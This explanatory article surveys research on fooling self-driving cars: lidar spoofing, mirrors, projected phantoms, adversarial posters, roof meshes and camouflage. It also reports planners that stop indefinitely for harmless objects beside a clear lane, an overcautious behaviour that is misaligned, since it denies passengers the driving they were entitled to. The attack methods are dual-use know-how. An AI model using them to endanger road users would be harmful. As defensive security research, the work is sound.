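The researchers tested the method on 300 recorded frames, trying to make a false obstacle appear 2 to 8 metres ahead. With 60 points, the attack succeeded about 75 per cent of the time. The average across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points was 43.3 per cent, which implies an average of roughly 27 per cent for 20 and 40 points. With a single starting position, the average was 18.9 per cent. When a 60-point pattern worked in one frame, its average success rate over the next 15 frames, or about a second and a half, stayed above 75 per cent.

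Apollo could mistake 60 points for a car because it kept only a few summary numbers for each grid cell. In one successful attack, the researchers added 20 points and Apollo detected an obstacle made up of 283, most of them ordinary reflections from the road. Suppose a cell holds three road points at a height of zero and the attacker adds one at 1.2 metres. The cell's mean height becomes 0.3 metres and its maximum 1.2, but those two numbers do not show that three of the four points lie on the road. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground reflections before calculating the summary numbers.

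Two cases run in Apollo's simulator tested how the car would respond to a false obstacle just ahead of it. In the first, the car was moving at 43 kilometres an hour and came to a standstill within a second. In the second, the car was waiting at a red light and did not move when the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default only if it is at least 15 metres away, and this one was closer.

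These cases show only what Apollo planned, because the simulator did not model physics and moved the car exactly as planned. Stopping from 43 kilometres an hour in one second takes a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. Nobody had pointed a laser at a moving car either, and Cao and colleagues acknowledged that aiming precisely at a lidar on a passing vehicle was an unsolved problem. The freezing case is more plausible in this respect because the target stands still.

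### What newer lidars changed

The 2019 attack required white-box access to Apollo. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) dropped that requirement and raised the number of stable points to 200. Both studies used the Velodyne VLP-16 lidar and assumed that an attacker could reproduce a pattern chosen in advance.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested these assumptions on a wider range of lidars, nine in all. The attack was easier on the VLP-16 than anyone had shown. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees and drew recognisable cars, people and letters. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so the attacker could copy one without exploiting a weakness in the network. Defences that rely on false obstacles having too few points would fail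 against such a copy.

The VLP-16 was also the only lidar on which they could draw a chosen shape. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. Most newer models vary the time between pulses at random, which prevents an attacker from predicting when the lidar will fire and setting the delay to match. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. One newer model instead sends its pulses in pairs with a particular gap and rejects most light that doesn't match, which is called fingerprinting. Makers probably added these features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but the features also hinder attackers.

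But they do not rule out false obstacles. Sato and colleagues modelled the random errors they had measured, applied them to the points of a false car 0 to 14 metres ahead, and ran five versions of PointPillars, a common lidar detector, on the result. Each version had been trained on a different dataset. The table shows how often each one detected something at the false car's position.

| Training data | Predictable timing | Random error of about 1.5 m | Random error of up to 45 m | Average over five lidars with random timing |
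|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 2% | 39% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 26% | 7% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 48% | 0% | 10% |
| Lyft | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random timing protected three versions fairly well and the other two hardly at all. The Lyft and nuScenes versions could detect a car from as few as ten scattered points, which helps with distant or partly hidden cars but also makes them easy to fool with noise. The test was lenient because it counted any detected box that overlapped the false car's position, whatever the box's size. This may help explain why the KITTI version did worse with large errors than with small ones. Fingerprinting at its present strength reduced the success of false obstacles by only 3 per cent on average, because the hundred or so points that got through were usually enough.

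In a hiding attack, the attacker only wants to remove a car from the point cloud and does not need to control where its points go. Sato and colleagues flooded the lidar with pulses, which moved the real points to random distances without the need to predict the lidar's timing. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real vehicles for more than ten seconds. Fingerprinting helped much more against this kind of attack. In the modelled tests, it reduced the success rate by 63 per cent on average compared with the VLP-16, because an attacker who can move only a hundred points leaves most of a car visible. With newer lidars, an attacker may therefore find it easier to hide a real car than to fake one, whereas with cars that remember traffic signs, it is easier to fake a sign than to hide one.

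The detector results come from calculations on recorded scenes, and the physical tests did not involve a car driving itself. Sato and colleagues injected only 28 points into one of the newer lidars, mainly because their laser did not match its unusual wavelength.

### Mirrors

Random timing and fingerprinting do nothing against a mirror, because the light that comes back is the lidar's own pulse. If a pulse hits a mirror, travels on to a wall and returns the same way, the lidar calculates

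measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the wall

and places the point straight ahead along the original line. With the mirror 6 metres away and the wall 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a surface 11 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be only open road.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) put flat mirror tiles at the edge of an intersection so that the reflection appeared in the path of a Kia Soul running Autoware. With two tiles, Autoware detected an unknown object. It detected a car with 65 per cent confidence with four tiles and 74 per cent with six.

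They then let Autoware drive at 8 kilometres an hour towards the six-tile arrangement. The car stopped for the false vehicle, and the angle of the mirrors determined when. At one angle, the obstacle appeared suddenly when the car had nearly completed its turn, and the car braked sharply. At another, it appeared early and the car stopped before the turn. The attack therefore succeeded at the system level on a real vehicle, which the laser studies had not shown, although a needless stop at that speed is only a nuisance.

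The more serious outcome, a collision, occurred only in the CARLA simulator, where Yahia and colleagues used their measurements to add false points to a car's lidar data. The car braked from more than 25 kilometres an hour to a stop in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements they list, including one that produced only about 25 points.

Whether the cars collide depends heavily on the second car. At 25 kilometres an hour, a driver who follows two seconds behind, reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the first car would stop about 7 metres short of it. The simulation therefore shows that a false obstacle can cause a rear-end collision when the following car is too close or too slow to react, as can any other sudden stop.

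A mirror can also hide objects. When one was placed in front of a traffic cone, the cone disappeared from the point cloud at every angle tested, and Autoware marked the space as free. Researchers have also designed solid objects whose shape makes lidar detectors miss them, but a flat mirror needs no such design. A thermal camera exposed the attack in both experiments. It showed the mirror in front of the cone as a cool rectangle, and it showed nothing where the lidar had placed the false car. Yahia and colleagues caution that hot weather can reduce the contrast and that small or distant mirrors are hard to see at a thermal camera's low resolution.

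### Projected people and split-second signs

Cameras can be fooled more simply, with a picture of an object. A detector trained only on real objects has learned what a pedestrian looks like but has not been trained to tell a pedestrian from a picture of one. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used "phantom" for any image without depth that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. They tested two commercial systems, Tesla's Autopilot in a Model X and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not control the car.

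At night, the researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 miles an hour. The car displayed a pedestrian and braked to 14 miles an hour, they report in a later article in Communications of the ACM. Projected lane lines also led the Tesla towards the oncoming lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The Mobileye device treated a projected speed-limit sign as real and showed the driver the wrong limit.

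A driver can easily notice a person projected onto the road for several seconds, so Nassi and colleagues measured how briefly an image could appear and still have an effect. They placed a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs onto it for between one and 24 video frames of about 41 milliseconds each. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds.

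In the final test, the researchers played a McDonald's advertisement on a television screen beside a campus road, with a stop sign hidden in one corner for half a second. A Tesla with newer hardware, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. This fits the later finding that many commercial cars store a sign once they have detected it.

Accounts differ on the shortest image that worked. According to the researchers' website, a sign lasting 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reposted WIRED article, attributes that figure to the Mobileye device and gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla. The two Tesla figures could both be right, because detection was certain only above 416 milliseconds and shorter signs may sometimes have worked. The longer figure is still better documented.

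The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a projected person. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes even when only the camera detects an obstacle. But Nassi told WIRED that a car will probably have some accidents if it ignores anything its other sensors do not confirm.

Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, replied in the same article that lidar would not have been susceptible and that most truly autonomous cars were therefore safe from these attacks. His claim about lidar follows from the fact that it measures distance, which an image on a billboard does not change. Whether the cars are safe depends on how each company's software resolves disagreements between sensors, which the researchers did not test.

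### The makers' replies

The researchers reported their results to both companies in 2019, and the companies' replies are known mostly through the researchers. Mobileye reportedly answered that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", because a sign recognition system had recognized an image of a sign. This is a reasonable description for a device that only informs the driver, but it does not address what a car should do if it acts on such readings.

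Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had altered the car's configuration by switching on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers replied that this did not affect the tests with the projected pedestrian or the lane lines, and left the stop-sign demonstration out of that version of their paper. After the billboard tests on newer hardware, Tesla wrote that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. The company had given a similar answer about the stickers that led a car into the wrong lane. A driver can override the car once it brakes for a phantom, but might not do so before the car behind has to react.

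### A detector for images without depth

Nassi and colleagues also built GhostBusters, a program that checks each sign the camera system has found. It uses only the camera and combines four small networks:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself masked out, and judges whether a sign would belong there.
- The surface network examines the sign's colours and texture for traces of bricks, leaves or other material behind a projection.
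- The light network checks the brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network uses the apparent motion between video frames. As the car moves, a real sign shifts against the more distant background, while a sign projected on a wall moves together with the wall.

GhostBusters uses a fifth network to combine the internal outputs of four other networks into one decision. On test images, it caught 99.4 per cent of the phantom signs without rejecting a real one. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 per cent. Across seven sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the average share of phantoms that got through from about 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent. When the researchers attacked the networks with eight white-box methods, the combined system was far more accurate than its individual networks.

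These results are strong, but they cover a narrow task. The phantoms were projected on nine surfaces and filmed from a car at night. The researchers used 80 per cent of the images for training and the rest for testing, so the same surfaces probably appear in both sets. The detector could do worse on a new kind of surface or on a bright screen. The test set held 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs and the detector had made no mistakes, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 1,700, and a car passes a great many signs. The detector also handles only signs. A false alarm about a pedestrian would be much more serious, because the car would ignore a real person.

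### Posters that look like the road

Each pixel of a camera image records a direction but not a distance, so a suitable pattern lying on the road can fill the same part of the image as an object standing on it. Earlier attacks exploited this with posters that had bright, abstract patterns. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tried to make posters that a driver would mistake for ordinary road surface.

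Their method, AdvRoad, trains a GAN on more than 2,000 photographs of road surfaces taken from a drone. As in PhysGAN, the generator has two goals:

L_G = L_style + λ · L_obj

The first term falls as the discriminator rates the poster more likely to be real road. The second falls as the 3D detector becomes more confident that a vehicle stands where the poster lies. Training averages over many scenes and positions. A second stage then searches for the poster that works best in one particular scene by changing only the generator's random input, as in the attack with generated logos. Both stages require white-box access to the detector.

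Wang and colleagues inserted car-sized posters into images from nuScenes and counted an attack as successful if the detector placed an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. They attacked six detectors (three designs, each tested with two image networks) and also tried three controls.

| Detector | No poster | Random pattern | Photo of a real vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet50 | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
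| BEVDet, Swin | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet50 | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet50 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer, Swin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

The column for ordinary photographs may be the most informative. Against one detector, a flat picture of a vehicle, chosen with no knowledge of the model, did almost as well as the optimised poster. The optimisation matters more for BEVFormer, and for keeping the poster inconspicuous. That disguise makes the poster less effective, since an earlier, garish one reached 91 per cent against BEVDet. But after the detectors were trained further with examples of each attack, the garish poster almost never worked, while AdvRoad still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time.

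The rates include any detection with a confidence above 0.1, although a driving system may well ignore detections that weak. When the detected object had to be within half a metre of the poster's centre, the rates fell to between 8 and 29 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also printed a poster and photographed it with their own camera, for which they had trained a detector. The detector reported a false vehicle in 49.4 per cent of images in sunlight, 28.3 per cent in shade and 19.5 per cent indoors. A tracker that waits for six consecutive detections would filter out many of these. If each image were independent, six false detections in a row would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time in sunlight. The true figure is likely to be higher, because successive images look alike and false detections probably come in runs. The tests didn't involve a vehicle, so they can't show whether a car would have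 braked.

### Pictures of people and striped patterns

Photographs of people, which are already common beside roads, pose the same problem as photographs of vehicles. The article in Communications of the ACM shows Faster R-CNN marking people in advertisements as pedestrians. *Fail2Drive*, a 2026 benchmark for driving models, includes an advertisement with a picture of a walking child. Such a test needs no attacker or optimisation, and the right response is clearer than for most altered scenes because a car should not brake for a picture.

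Two cameras side by side can avoid some of these mistakes, because together they measure depth. The software finds the same detail in both images and computes

distance = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is how far the detail shifts from one image to the other. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels and one 10 metres away by 30. A flat picture on a billboard then appears flat.

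The calculation depends on matching the right details, which is difficult with repeated stripes because they look alike. If the stripes are 20 pixels apart and the software matches one with the next, the shift changes from 10 pixels to 30, and a surface 30 metres away seems to be 10 metres away. In September 2026, researchers reported that striped patterns could change stereo depth measurements and trigger emergency braking. Such a pattern corrupts the distance measurement itself, so it doesn't have to look like an object, as a projected pedestrian does.

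### What an attacker needs

| Method | Sensor deceived | What it requires | Response of a driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses | Lidar | Precise aim, and predictable timing to draw a chosen shape | Stop in Apollo's simulator |
| Mirrors | Lidar | A suitable position and a real surface to reflect | Real car running Autoware stopped at 8 km/h |
| Projected pedestrian | Camera | Darkness and a surface to project on | Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
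| Sign in an advertisement | Camera | Control of a roadside screen | Tesla stopped |
| Road-coloured poster | Camera | The detector's parameters | Not tested |

The simplest methods, which use a mirror, a projector or a doctored advertisement, have affected real cars and need no access to a model. Optimised laser patterns and posters have succeeded only in simulation or against a detector. This is partly because a team can hire a projector more easily than it can aim a laser at a moving car. The simple methods also show the sensor something that closely resembles a real object, so they do not depend on the weaknesses of one network.

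None of these methods deceives lidar and cameras together. A car that braked only when both detected an obstacle would ignore every false obstacle in the table, but it would also ignore a real pedestrian whom one of them missed. Checking whether lidar points are physically plausible, for instance whether an object casts the expected shadow in the point cloud, can also catch some of the false obstacles without a second sensor.

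### Braking for nothing without an attacker

Most of these errors can also happen by accident. Shop windows, wet roads and glossy cars reflect laser pulses much as a mirror does, and a van may carry a life-size photograph of a person. If a car then slows sharply although the road ahead is clear, drivers call it *phantom braking*.

In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It had received 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking, often at highway speed and sometimes repeatedly on one journey. The regulator then knew of no resulting crashes or injuries. By May 2022 complaints had risen to 758.

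Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly, because many drivers never report it and others may do so after reading about the problem. Complaints also do not show what the car detected. Some cars may have braked for a false obstacle, and others for a real vehicle whose path the software predicted wrongly. The complaints do show that needless braking troubled ordinary drivers on public roads, with no sign that anyone had caused it deliberately.

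## Solid objects that sensors miss and ordinary ones that stop the planner, from 2019

The safeguards that help newer lidars resist spoofing don't help against mirrors or solid objects. Every point a solid object returns is genuine, and an attacker who uses one can choose only its shape, surface and position. From 2019, researchers tested whether those choices are enough to make a detector miss the object or the car next to it.

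### How a shape reaches the detector

Computer models usually describe a solid as a mesh, a surface made of small flat triangles. A lidar fires along fixed directions and records the first surface each pulse meets. Changing the mesh therefore can't move a point sideways. It can only move the point nearer or further along its own ray, or let the pulse miss the object and hit whatever is behind it. For a triangle that contains the corner v and faces in direction n, a ray in direction r from the lidar travels

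distance = (n · v) / (n · r)

If the triangle faces the lidar squarely, pushing it back 5 centimetres moves the point back 5 centimetres. If it is tilted by 60 degrees, n · r is 0.5, and moving it 5 centimetres along its normal moves the point 10 centimetres. The formula has a gradient, so a program can calculate how a small shift of any corner would change the point cloud.

In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues used a simulated laser of this kind to attack Apollo. They took the ray directions from a real street scan, so the object's points replaced exactly the background points it would have blocked.

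Apollo sorts points into grid cells and counts them, which made it hard to compute a useful gradient. Moving a point by a centimetre usually leaves every count unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. The researchers replaced the count with a soft one that shares each point between neighbouring cells. Along one dimension, a point 30 per cent of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the nearer cell and 0.3 to the other, and any movement changes both numbers. Apollo would have counted 1 and 0, and shapes that fooled the soft version did not always fool the real one. A steeper sharing rule reduced this mismatch because it was closer to a whole-number count but still gave a usable gradient.

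When gradients were available, the search started from a cube and moved its corners to lower the detector's confidence. A penalty discouraged large movements and jagged surfaces, which would be hard to print. The black-box method made random changes and kept the shapes that worked best. The table shows in how many of 45 combinations of position and orientation the detector missed the object.

| Method | 50 cm object | 75 cm object |
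|---|---|---|
| White-box, using gradients | 32 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Black-box, using random changes | 28 of 45 | 16 of 45 |

The larger object was harder to hide, and knowing the model's parameters helped less than one might expect. In three-quarters of attempts, other shapes made Apollo report an object of a class the researchers had chosen, such as a pedestrian.

Cao and colleagues also printed a full-size object, optimised for several positions and angles at once, and drove a car with a lidar past it. Apollo's detector missed the object in all 36 frames, and missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18. The detector therefore missed the printed object more often, but successive frames of one drive are not independent tests, and a person rather than Apollo was driving.

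### A car hidden by its roof load

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) looked for an object that would hide the vehicle carrying it, not just itself. They put a mesh on the roof, where other traffic seldom blocks it and where people already carry furniture and canoes. They wanted one shape that would work on any car in any scene, so they optimised it over thousands of cars in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings.

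A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one car and then keeps the best. If an attack suppresses only the best box, the next one takes its place. The search therefore lowers the scores of all of them together:

minimise Σ −IoU · log(1 − s)

Here s is a proposed box's confidence, and IoU is its overlap with the car's true box, measured by area. A box with an overlap of 0.8 contributes 1.84 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.55 at a confidence of 0.5. Boxes that barely overlap the true box contribute little.

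The best shape hid 77 per cent of cars from the detector PIXOR and 81 per cent from a variant of it. The attack hid fewer from PointPillar (58 per cent) and PointRCNN (32 per cent), even though the researchers designed a separate mesh for each. Tu and colleagues suspect that PointRCNN is harder to fool because it proposes a box for every point, and a nearby car returns too many points for the attack to suppress all the boxes. The attack almost never worked on PointRCNN close to the lidar, but it improved with distance. That makes it less worrying for braking at low speed than for driving on a fast road, where the car has to detect vehicles from far away.

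As with Agent-OBJ, a strict overlap rule may inflate these rates. A car counted as missed if no box overlapped it by more than 0.7, so a box shifted lengthways by just over 70 centimetres would fail for a 4-metre car.

An unoptimised sphere of the same size had little effect, so the shape mattered. The most useful results for a tester came from familiar objects. Tu and colleagues put furniture and sports equipment on the roof, then used the search to turn each object, shift it slightly and move its surface by up to 3 centimetres.

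| Roof load | Cars PIXOR missed, ordinary shape | Cars PIXOR missed, altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

An unmodified canoe on the roof made the detector miss more than a quarter of the cars it had previously found. Its training data probably included few cars with loaded roofs, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

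All of these tests inserted simulated points into recorded data. Five years later, in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that few groups had shared their code or set-ups and that differences in hardware made results hard to compare. They published a common test procedure, with the rooftop mesh as its standard case. They printed one of their objects, put it on a small model car and found that it still worked against a real lidar. But they left physical tests out of the procedure because such tests are expensive and nobody has standardised them.

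### Position without a special shape

An oddly shaped object on a car's roof attracts attention and must be manufactured precisely. In 2021, Zhu, Miao and colleagues described an attack that needs no special shape in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* They reasoned that a lidar detector learns what a car looks like from where its points lie. A few extra points in the wrong places, especially around the car's edges, can distort that outline enough to push the detector's confidence below its detection threshold. Any object that reflects laser light can supply these points.

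The attacker's task is then to find the smallest set of locations X such that

highest confidence of any box near the target car < detection threshold

after a random cluster of points appears at each location in X. The program first tries many sets of locations around the target and keeps the set that lowers the confidence most. It then scores each location separately and selects the few that matter. It needs only the detector's outputs, together with scans of the target from a similar lidar, so this is a black-box attack.

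The method hid the target car 93 per cent of the time on a public dataset. In a physical test, two commercial drones hovered near the outline of a parked or leading car while the victim vehicle drove forward, and the researchers report a success rate of 88.5 per cent. A related study, *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, used cardboard and road signs to mislead networks that label every lidar point.

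The "arbitrary objects" in the title work only in particular places. The search picks the worst locations out of a great many, so the 93 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a passing bird or a badly placed sign would hide a car by accident. The result does show that looking only for strangely shaped objects is not an adequate defence.

### One object against both sensors

For several years, researchers who had successfully attacked one sensor often recommended adding another. They argued that as long as one sensor stays correct, some fusion rule can produce the correct result. If an attack affects only the lidar, for example, a well-designed rule can use the camera's output.

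The assumption that one source stays correct is the weak point, and Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out to break it in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects lidar, while a spoofing laser had never been shown to fool a camera detector. Shape affects both sensors, so denting a traffic cone moves the lidar points it returns and changes its outline and shading in the camera image.

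The researchers began with the mesh of a normal object and simulated both sensors from their mounting positions on the car. They then adjusted the mesh until the fused output no longer contained the object. They attacked the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware with full knowledge of both systems, testing each of three object types in 100 recorded KITTI scenes.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Objects inserted into recorded scenes | Over 91% missed by fusion |
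| Same objects against a different fusion algorithm | About 75% missed |
| Printed object, real lidar on a vehicle | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed object in a miniature scene, camera and lidar | Missed at 85–90% of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving in a simulator | Hit the altered cone in 100 of 100 runs |
| Apollo with a normal cone | Hit it in 0 of 100 runs |

The simulator result is the strongest, because the whole driving system was running and the normal cone served as a control. The physical evidence has a gap, because the 107 frames tested only the lidar and the test of both sensors together was at miniature scale.

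A car may also have an emergency brake that relies on radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues reply that such brakes failed to prevent 60 per cent of crashes in a study of popular cars, and that an emergency stop can still lead to a collision from behind. These are fair reasons not to rely on the brake, but one that works 40 per cent of the time would still have kept the attack from a perfect score. Hitting a plastic cone also does little damage. The experiment matters mainly because it showed that two sensors can fail together for the same physical reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than designers had assumed.

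### What fusion research had covered by 2026

Few similar results followed. A 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues covered 48 studies of attacks on perception published between 2019 and 2025, and only seven of them attacked fusion. Three of those seven manipulated just one sensor and relied on fusion to pass the error on. Another used objects that interfered with lidar, camera and radar simultaneously. Only 15 of the 48 studies included a real-world test.

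Meanwhile, sixteen studies proposed sensor fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had just described. Khan and colleagues attribute this lack of testing partly to the extra equipment and wider expertise needed to attack several sensors, and partly to a belief that redundancy is secure in itself.

To challenge that belief, they pasted pictures of pedestrians into camera images and matching clusters of points into the lidar data, to simulate an attacker who deceives both sensors at once. They tested this creation attack only in edited data, and concede that producing the same signals on a road would be much harder. Still, checking whether the sensors agree gives a fusion system no basis for rejecting a false pedestrian that appears at the same spot in both. Agent-OBJ, also from 2026, exploited the opposite case, in which both detectors miss a generated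 pedestrian.

### Camouflage for cars that rely on cameras

Some manufacturers avoid reconciling different sensors by using cameras alone. Their networks combine images from cameras around the car into an overhead grid, called a bird's-eye view, whose cells hold learned features instead of colours. Detection, mapping and sometimes planning start from this grid. Earlier vehicle camouflage targeted detectors that process a single image, and a printed patch covers too little of a car to work from every side.

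Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attacked the grid itself. They rendered each scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once without any car, which makes a counterfactual pair. If B_car and B_empty are the two resulting grids, the search looks for the paint pattern that solves

minimise the average of |B_car − B_empty| near the car's position

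A perfect solution would leave the network with the same features as an empty road. Restricting the average to the area near the car was essential, because the car affects only about 3 per cent of the grid. On the main detector, average precision for the normally painted car was 0.618. The full method lowered it to 0.191, while the same search over the whole grid lowered it only to 0.612. Attacking the detector's confidence scores directly, as most earlier work did, lowered it to 0.564.

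The researchers then covered a full-size Audi with the printed pattern and photographed it with a six-camera rig. They counted the cars that a detector found in normal paint but missed in camouflage. For comparison, they tested CNCA, an earlier camouflage designed to fool single-image detectors.

| Detector | CNCA | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
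| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

In CNCA's tests, a bold pattern designed for a different kind of detector already hid the car in roughly a third of cases, so much of the effect may come from any unusual paintwork. CNCA's own pattern raised that share by 7 to 22 percentage points. Testing a random pattern of similar colours would have better separated the effect of unusual paintwork from that of CNCA's design. The detectors still found the car in about half the images, and a tracker could fill in many of the missed detections. The pattern does not work against lidar.

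### A lane that is clear but counts as blocked

In all of these attacks, the car's software perceives the road incorrectly. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, studied attacks that work even when the software perceives the road correctly. They suspected that developers would make planners too cautious because a single fatal crash can badly damage a company, and that anyone could exploit this caution with a few harmless objects. They call the result a *semantic denial of service*, in which the software keeps running normally but the car no longer drives as it should.

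One of the rules at fault, from Apollo, decides whether a lane is wide enough to drive through. It starts by treating the full width of the lane as usable. For each stationary object on the left, it moves the left edge of the usable space to 0.4 metres beyond the object's inner side, as a safety margin, unless the edge is already further in. It does the same on the right. Apollo treats the lane as blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car, which it takes to be 2.11 metres wide.

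Suppose a narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide and a cardboard box stands just outside it on each side. The two margins together take up to 0.8 metres from the lane, leaving

2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The car needs 2.11, so it stops even though nothing is in its lane. On a single-lane road it has no other path, and because the boxes never move, it never starts again. Autoware has a similar rule with a margin three times as large, so the fault can also appear on wider roads.

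A human driver would slow down and pass between the boxes with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. The planner's safety margin is sensible, because a box might be slightly closer than the lidar measures or the car might wander a little in its lane. But the planner applies the same margin at any speed, and so wrongly treats the lane as impassable.

### Searching for rules that are too cautious

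A test for collisions has an obvious failure condition, but a stop is usually the right response to an obstacle. Wan and colleagues therefore needed a way to decide when stopping is wrong. Their tool, PlanFuzz, uses what they call *planning invariants*, which combine a driving situation, a set of conditions on nearby objects and a required behaviour. For a car following its lane, the invariant is

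if every object is off the lane and none is heading towards it, the car must not stop

This is a metamorphic relation like DeepRoad's, with an irrelevant object instead of snow.

PlanFuzz starts from a recorded scene in which the planner behaves normally and adds objects with random sizes and positions. If an object breaks the conditions, for example by lying partly in the lane, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted place. It then runs the planner, keeps the most promising scenes, and varies and recombines them.

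PlanFuzz identifies promising scenes by measuring how close the values in the planner's code are to changing its decision. It needs these values because the decision is only "drive" or "stop", and a scene that almost causes a stop gives the same result as an empty road. In the lane rule, a usable width of 2.7 metres is 0.59 metres above the limit. If moving one box reduces the width to 2.3 metres, the car still drives, but the margin falls to 0.19 metres, and the search continues from that scene. PlanFuzz bypasses the perception stages by giving the planner each object's exact position and type, so any failure must come from the planning.

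The tool found nine flaws across two versions of Apollo and one version of Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from ever changing lanes and so from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. For example, Apollo lets vehicles through a junction with stop signs in the order they arrived, but it could mistake bicycles parked beside the road for waiting traffic and wait for them to leave.

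PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. It took 208 seconds without the measure of closeness and 165 seconds without the step that moves objects to permitted places. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine flaws in 24 hours. The researchers measured these times on starting scenes in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, so they somewhat overstate its speed, but this does not easily explain why the general-purpose tool failed.

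In a simulator with all of Autoware running, the car stopped about 10 metres before a pair of boxes beside an empty lane and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car between a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park and gave the recorded lidar data to Autoware. In every frame, Autoware detected both objects correctly and its planner decided to stop. Because a person was driving, this test confirms the planner's decision but doesn't show how the car would have behaved under Autoware's control.

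### Robotaxis brought to a halt

Commercial cars have shown similar behaviour, although outsiders can rarely determine the cause. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a Waymo taxi got stuck for more than ten minutes beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. It called remote staff twice, which made the situation worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect that the planner was at fault, but Waymo had not published an explanation.

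In July 2023 members of a group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco to protest against the expansion of driverless services. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. The method required no knowledge of the software, and it worked on commercial vehicles in ordinary traffic, which few of the optimised attacks have done.

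PlanFuzz reported the boxes beside the lane, but it would not have reported the protests, because its invariants cover only objects that a driver could safely ignore. Stopping for a loose object on the bonnet is reasonable. A human driver would stop too, then get out and remove it, but a driverless car has nobody to do that.

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the outage caused a surge in these requests. The check delays a single car by a few seconds, but the delays grew when hundreds of cars needed it at once.

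### Different faults, different repairs

Developers can improve a detector that misses a car with a canoe on its roof. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR on cars carrying randomly shaped lumps, then designed a new mesh to hide cars from the retrained version. The new mesh hid 14 per cent of cars, compared with 77 per cent before retraining, and retraining did not reduce accuracy on ordinary scenes.

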